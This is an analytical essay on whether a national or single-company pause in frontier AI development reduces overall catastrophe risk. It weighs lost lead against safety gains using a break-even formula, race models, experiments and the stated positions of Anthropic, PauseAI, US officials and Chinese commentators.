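A 12-month halt produces a net delay of 10.8 months if the rebound is 10 percent, six months if it is 50 percent and just over one month if it is 90 percent. In a discussion of a 2023 post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, one commenter gave these three rebound figures as the open possibilities for a pause in the United States alone. Christiano had warned in the post that stopping large training runs in the West without stopping new hardware would lead to faster catch-up growth later. Nobody had measured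 the rebound.

Knowing what developers can do during the pause narrows the range somewhat. With computing power growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, chips contribute about 60 percent of normal progress and algorithms about 40 percent. Once they had trained new models, American companies could recover about 60 percent of the lost progress if they had kept buying chips but done no research, or about 40 percent if they had done research but bought no chips. A ban on large training runs that allowed both could let them recover nearly all of it, apart from the months needed for the first new training run.

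A rebound after a pause also restores some of the leader's advantage. Suppose a 12-month halt leaves China level with the United States, and American companies then recover half the lost progress. The American companies would again be ahead, by about six months, although Chinese developers would have new models to distill and would soon begin to close the gap. The same recovery would cut the delay in AI progress to six months, so supporters of a pause can't count on both a full year's delay and a quick return to the old lead.

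The net delay also depends on how fast developers would have gone without a pause. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. If a steadier pace avoided two months of such interruptions in a year, a slowdown planned to delay American developers by three months would delay them by only one.

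## Deciding whether the delay does more harm than good

A pause can shorten careful developers' lead by several months and still be worthwhile. A smaller lead does harm mainly by making it more likely that a less careful developer will be first to build a decisive capability, such as AI that can carry out AI research without human help. Anyone deciding on a pause has to weigh that added danger against the danger the pause removes.

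### A break-even rule

Suppose a careful leader would cause a catastrophe with probability *r*₀ without a pause and *r*₁ after one, and a less careful developer would cause one with probability *R*. If the less careful developer has a chance *p* of arriving first, the total risk without a pause is

(1 − *p*) × *r*₀ + *p* × *R*

The pause replaces *r*₀ with the smaller *r*₁, but it also raises *p*. The two effects cancel out when *p* rises by

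*d* = (1 − *p*) × (*r*₀ − *r*₁) / (*R* − *r*₁)

A pause that raises *p* by less than *d* lowers the total risk, and one that raises it by more does net harm.

Suppose a pause cuts the leader's risk from 10 percent to 7 percent, the less careful developer's risk is 20 percent, and the leader would certainly have arrived first without the pause. Then *d* is 3/13, or about 23 percentage points. If the pause gave the less careful developer a one-in-five chance of arriving first, the total risk would still fall slightly, from 10 percent to 9.6 percent. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

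| Assumption changed | Largest acceptable rise in the less careful developer's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 23 points |
| Less careful developer's risk is 40% | 9 points |
| Less careful developer's risk is 10% | 100 points |
| Leader's risk falls by 6 points | 38 points |
| Leader's risk falls by 1.5 points | 13 points |
| Less careful developer already had a 20% chance of arriving first | 18 points |
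| Less careful developer already had a 50% chance of arriving first | 12 points |

The less careful developer's risk affects the limit most. Doubling that risk lowers the limit to 9 points and halving it raises the limit to 100, while halving or doubling the safety gain moves the limit only to 13 or 38. If the less careful developer's risk is only 10 percent, that developer is no more dangerous than the leader would have been without pausing, so the pause can't raise the total risk, whoever wins. The pause still has to produce some safety gain, because without one it can only do harm.

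Dividing all three risks by ten leaves the limit at 23 points. So people whose estimates of AI's danger differ by a factor of ten can still agree about whether a particular pause is worthwhile.

The rule assumes that only the first arrival matters, for instance because the winner can protect everyone from later systems. If instead both developers finish and each independently causes a catastrophe with the probabilities above, the total risk is 28 percent without a pause and 25.6 percent with one, whichever finishes first. The pause is then worthwhile however much of the lead is lost, but it lowers the risk by only 2.4 percentage points.

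### Months of lead and the chance of arriving first

Applying the rule requires turning a lead in months into a chance of arriving first. A developer with a six-month lead may still arrive second, because either side might make a discovery or run into an obstacle. The next table assumes that the gap between the two arrival dates follows a bell curve centred on the present lead, with a standard deviation of six months. This means the actual gap falls within six months of the expected one about two times in three. The table uses the same risks as the first example.

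| Lead before the pause | Chance that the less careful developer arrives first | Lead the pause can cost before it does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31% | 2.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 14% | 4 months |
| 12 months | 2% | 8 months |
| 24 months | Almost none | Nearly 20 months |

If the lead is 6.5 months, a three-month halt passes this test. Under the previous section's projections, a six-month halt would leave a lead of 0.5 to 6.5 months, so it passes only if followers slow down considerably without new American models. To pass, a 12-month halt that left a lead of half a month would have to cut the leader's own risk from 10 percent to just under 4 percent. That may be possible, since a longer pause should also allow more safety work.

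### What the extra months buy

Nobody knows how much safety a month of research produces. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this matters. In the paper's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1 percent a month while delaying AI by no more than a year. Safety research has to cut the final model's risk by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings, before the model is finished. If a company used all its computers for safety research, this would take about 17 months, and the schedule allows 30. But if the research were only half as productive as assumed, it would take 34 months, and no policy could meet both targets.

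How a company uses its time may matter more than how much time it has. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leading developer and a follower during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. The follower starts six months behind, learns about safety half as fast, and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The table gives the chance that either developer causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger ends when the first developer finishes, and in the last column, it continues until both have finished.

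| What the leader does | Danger ends at first arrival | Danger ends when both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses its computers for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits AI research to 5% of its computing power and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for its own AI research | 87% | 97% |
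| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

By the paper's formulas, a year spent on safety research cuts the danger of every later AI model by 89 percent, compared with 40 percent for a year spent serving customers. Serving customers reduces the danger because the paper assumes that developers learn something about safety even when they don't work on it.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the starting risk of 75 percent for a single developer comes from an AI Futures Project example and Gan, an economist, chose many of the other inputs. Gan also used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the results. The comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages themselves. The rules in the last two rows would make the leader safer if it had no competitor, but with a follower racing they raise the total risk above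 that of an unrestricted race.

They do so because they slow the leader late, when its models are already dangerous and the follower can catch up. A paused developer still runs risks from the models it has. Under Gan's formulas, this risk is about 0.2 percent a month at the start of the 18-month period, 1.8 percent after a year and 5 percent after 15 months, though safety work would lower it during a pause. At full speed, three-quarters of the risk comes in the last three months.

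A surgical pause is timed for the months just before models become dangerous, when research is probably most useful because the models are more advanced. But a developer that waits too long loses the chance to protect itself during the most dangerous period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when models will develop dangerous capabilities. A cautious planner should accept losing some research time by pausing early, since a late pause could fail completely.

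### How careful the unpaused developers are

The break-even rule depends most on *R*, the less careful developer's risk, and the evidence about it is poor. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about such weapons far less often than American models. Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers at Chinese companies are worried about safety, but thinks this hasn't yet brought the companies' practices up to American standards.

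Anthropic competes with these companies, so independent ratings deserve more weight. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI got Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The institute cautioned that companies earn higher grades for voluntary commitments and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese business, and that China relies more on regulation.

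Chinese law imposes duties that American federal law doesn't. Since 2023, companies have had to assess and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. But the rules emphasize political content, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden topics may still be easy to misuse or hard to control. Some companies have also become more cautious, including Z.ai and Tencent, which took extra precautions before releasing GLM-5.3 and Hy4.

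The American record is also mixed. It includes the attack on Hugging Face, lesser incidents at Anthropic and Anthropic's weakened promise to pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents and stopped some of their work in response. The incidents don't prove that American companies are more reckless, because stronger models can cause more trouble and outsiders might never hear about a comparable accident at a company that publishes less.

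On this evidence, Chinese developers disclose less, their models' safeguards are usually weaker, and they more often publish weights, which nobody can take back. All of this makes misuse more likely. The evidence is much weaker on the risk of losing control of a very advanced system, because a model's refusal rate doesn't measure whether its developer can contain the model. An *R* of 12 percent would fit the evidence as well as one of 20 percent, and it would raise the break-even limit from 23 points to 60. If only one company paused, the relevant competitors would be mostly American, and the gap in carefulness between the best- and worst-graded American companies was also large.

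The leader can also make followers more careful by sharing safety research. If published methods lowered *R* from 20 percent to 15 percent, the limit would rise to 38 points. Sharing matters even more in Gan's scenario when the follower finishes anyway. A 12-month pause by the leader then leaves a 94 percent risk of catastrophe, but the risk falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Some safety methods may make models more capable, so the leader would have to choose what to publish.

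### Why close competitors skimp on safety

A leader with a competitor close behind may itself become less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

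Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

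*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ / *e*), or complete safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance rises to 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the same drop in the lead raises the chance from 40 to 60 percent.

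Disaster becomes more likely as more teams compete. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. If neither of the two teams knows its own or the other's capability, the chance falls to 50 percent. Publishing precise estimates of the gap between teams could therefore be harmful, although a government can hardly plan a pause without them.

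The model supports the objection to a partial pause, since a smaller lead makes the leader itself more dangerous. In the earlier example, a pause cut the leader's risk from 10 percent to 7 percent. If the need to hurry afterwards raised it to 9 percent, the largest acceptable increase in the less careful developer's chance would drop from 23 percentage points to 9.

But the model leaves out most of what a pause is for. Each team's capability is fixed, so nobody can spend time on research that makes later models safer at the same speed of development, and followers can't learn from the leader. Armstrong and colleagues also left out fuzzy information, different levels of enmity between teams, and gradual adjustment. All the teams have the same attitudes, so none is careful or careless by nature. The formula is good evidence that a lead can be useful for safety, but it can't show whether using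 up some of that lead on safety research does more harm than good.

Enmity also helps explain why people who agree about the months disagree about a pause. If a rival's success counts as a partial loss, the *R* in the break-even rule becomes *R* + (1 − *R*) × *e*. If *R* is 20 percent and the enmity *e* is 0.3, this comes to 44 percent, and the limit falls from 23 points to 8. An official who considers a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe would accept a rise of only 3 points. That official could believe Chinese developers are as careful as American ones and still oppose a pause.

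### Whether restraint invites restraint

The calculations so far have treated the follower's attitude as fixed, but it may respond to what the leader does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had several hundred people play a game in pairs. In each round, players chose safe development and advanced one step, or unsafe development and advanced one and a half. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it.

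Players tended to copy each other. In the full statistical models, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round, while a safe choice made a switch to safety more likely. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers had not registered either pattern as a hypothesis in advance, and the data didn't support the hypotheses they did register. Volunteers playing for small stakes are also a poor substitute for governments. The experiment suggests that restraint can spread when the other side sees it, but it is weak evidence that China would follow the United States.

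In theory, too, the answer depends on the circumstances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster whenever their capabilities get ahead of safety. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels, both firms racing or both pacing themselves can be stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Higher risk and faster safety progress both favour pacing. A leader who publishes convincing evidence of danger may therefore do more to slow a rival than one who only stops.

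Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all companies. Three competing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research stretches this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4 percent. If only one company adopts the limit, its competitors slow down only partway because, although they share the danger, each still gains commercially from arriving earlier.

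A leading country may not need its rival's cooperation to start a pause. In Gan's two-country scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 27 percent if both countries do. The leader can't pause alone for longer without losing its lead, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. The leader could therefore pause alone for the first year while it negotiates, provided that its lead lasts that long and that the danger ends once the first country finishes development. If both countries go on to finish, the risk is still 79 percent after a joint 24-month pause.

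A rival may take advantage of a leader's restraint, but it may also become reckless because it fears the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their existence, and warns that foreign governments might otherwise develop AI more and more recklessly to keep up. On that view, a leader that is pulling away may provoke more dangerous behaviour than one that has slowed down.

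### The American case for speed, and for a larger lead

American officials mostly oppose slowing down because they want to stay ahead of China. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Global Times article republished by Russian state media, cites Reuters reports on two of them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to answer for what they build but also thought it important to stay ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

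The best argument for this position is that a lost lead might be permanent. If the first country to build a decisive system can keep others from building one, the others can't catch up later, while some safety problems can be fixed as development continues. But a catastrophe would be permanent too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable could come to tolerate a risk of losing control above 10 percent. The officials' argument also doesn't distinguish a six-week delay from a two-year halt, though the six-week delay would give up only a fraction of the lead.

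Anthropic accepts that the lead matters and wants to enlarge it. In the February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct". The company hopes that tighter chip controls and less distillation will secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects AI to transform the economy and the military balance. According to one analysis it cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

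Anthropic gives two reasons why a larger lead would help safety. The first is that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper testing, much as in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, and governments hesitate to regulate them. The second is its belief that China would be more willing to negotiate with a country far ahead of it. The table of leads above supports the general idea, since a leader 12 months ahead could lose about twice as much time to a pause before being caught as one 6.5 months ahead.

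A lead that large would be unusual, though, since the average in Epoch AI's data is seven months. If tighter controls take years to work, widening the lead first could delay the pause until after the dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei avoids part of this problem by proposing to slow down and tighten controls at the same time. The claim about negotiations is also less certain than the claim about racing, because a country falling further behind may become more reckless instead.

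### Qian's objection

Zilan Qian complains that nobody who wants a larger lead over China will say when it is large enough. Qian argues that the fear of losing to China is mostly psychological and persists whatever the benchmarks show. When they show the United States ahead, people point to another Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data.

Qian thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat a few examples as if they described the whole country. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Qian also argues that China's surveillance data is of little use for training language models, which learn mainly from the same internet text everywhere. The most valuable later training requires specialised data that Chinese companies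 still buy.

This argument is persuasive about the particular advantages, and it explains how "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason not to regulate. But some anxiety about the lead is reasonable, because measurements of it differ by several months and the follower's future speed is uncertain. Under the break-even rule, any lead can justify some delay, so it is better to ask how much delay than whether the lead is large enough. A policymaker who states the risks and the uncertainty can work out a rough answer. Someone who still refuses any delay at a lead of 24 months would have to explain which of those estimates is wrong.

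### PauseAI's defence of acting alone

The campaign group PauseAI wants a global pause but doesn't think countries should wait for one. In its proposal, PauseAI (2024) wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and named the United States and California in particular because nearly all the leading companies are there. It added that countries can't be expected to pause for long if others don't, so the pause eventually has to become global.

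People who defend acting alone also argue that an American pause would slow AI development worldwide, because competitors would have no new frontier research to imitate. The projections in the previous section give this argument some support for a pause of up to about a year, but much less for a longer one.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that a national pause might let a worse actor build human-level AI first, and that this could be worse than no pause. To prevent this, it proposes a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. It also accepts that less careful companies catching up would be a fair objection to a pause with a fixed end date, but replies that PauseAI wants development to resume only when someone can prove that AI is safe.

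The reply is convincing for companies bound by the pause, which would have to meet the condition however far they had caught up, but not for a foreign developer outside it. PauseAI's case for acting alone therefore depends either on other countries joining before the lead runs out or on the judgement that the leading companies are too dangerous to leave unpaused while other countries decide whether to join. On the second view, *r*₀ is nearly as high as *R*, and the break-even rule allows a large loss of lead if the pause substantially lowers the leader's risk.

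### Chinese commentators and containment

The Chinese experts in Sputnik's article see both Amodei's proposal and the officials' opposition to it as ways of holding China back. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings about runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade ministry institute, thought Americans expected others to treat them the way they would treat others.

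The article appeared in state media, but its main observation is accurate. Amodei did pair slowing down with tighter controls on China, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the controls were the real purpose. Ma's prediction that "no company will actually slow down" has proved less accurate. Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run, and OpenAI stopped much of its own work within days.

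If Beijing suspects that a pause is a trick, it has no reason to reciprocate, and the chip controls that protect the US lead make a trick seem more plausible. The United States could reduce this suspicion by sharing evidence of accidents, by letting outsiders verify that its companies have slowed down, or by offering to relax some controls in return for matching limits. Relaxing controls would shrink the US lead if China then broke its promise, so the United States would need reliable inspections first.

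### Capabilities that already exist

The break-even rule is about who reaches a new capability first. It doesn't measure the harm from existing capabilities spreading to criminals and small groups, who can do damage without being first. For them, the important quantity is the time between when they get a dangerous capability and when defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits.

A careful developer's head start can give defenders time to fix security bugs before attackers get a comparable model. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Suppose defenders need nine months with a new model to finish their repairs, but open-weight developers match that model after five. Attackers then have four months to exploit the remaining bugs.

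- If the leaders pause after building the model and do nothing else, attackers still have four months.
- If the leaders use the pause to help defenders finish in seven months, attackers have two.
- If the leaders pause before building it and an open-weight developer gets there alone, defenders and attackers start on the same day. Attackers then have nine months.
- If followers can't build it without copying the leaders, the capability doesn't spread during the pause at all.

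A pause can therefore slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while making the race more dangerous. A year-long national halt might keep the next dangerous capability away from criminals, yet leave the American lead close to zero. Conversely, if the leaders stopped for only a few weeks to improve their own safety, they could lower the risk of the next frontier model and lose little of their lead, but this would hardly reduce the risk from weights people had already downloaded.
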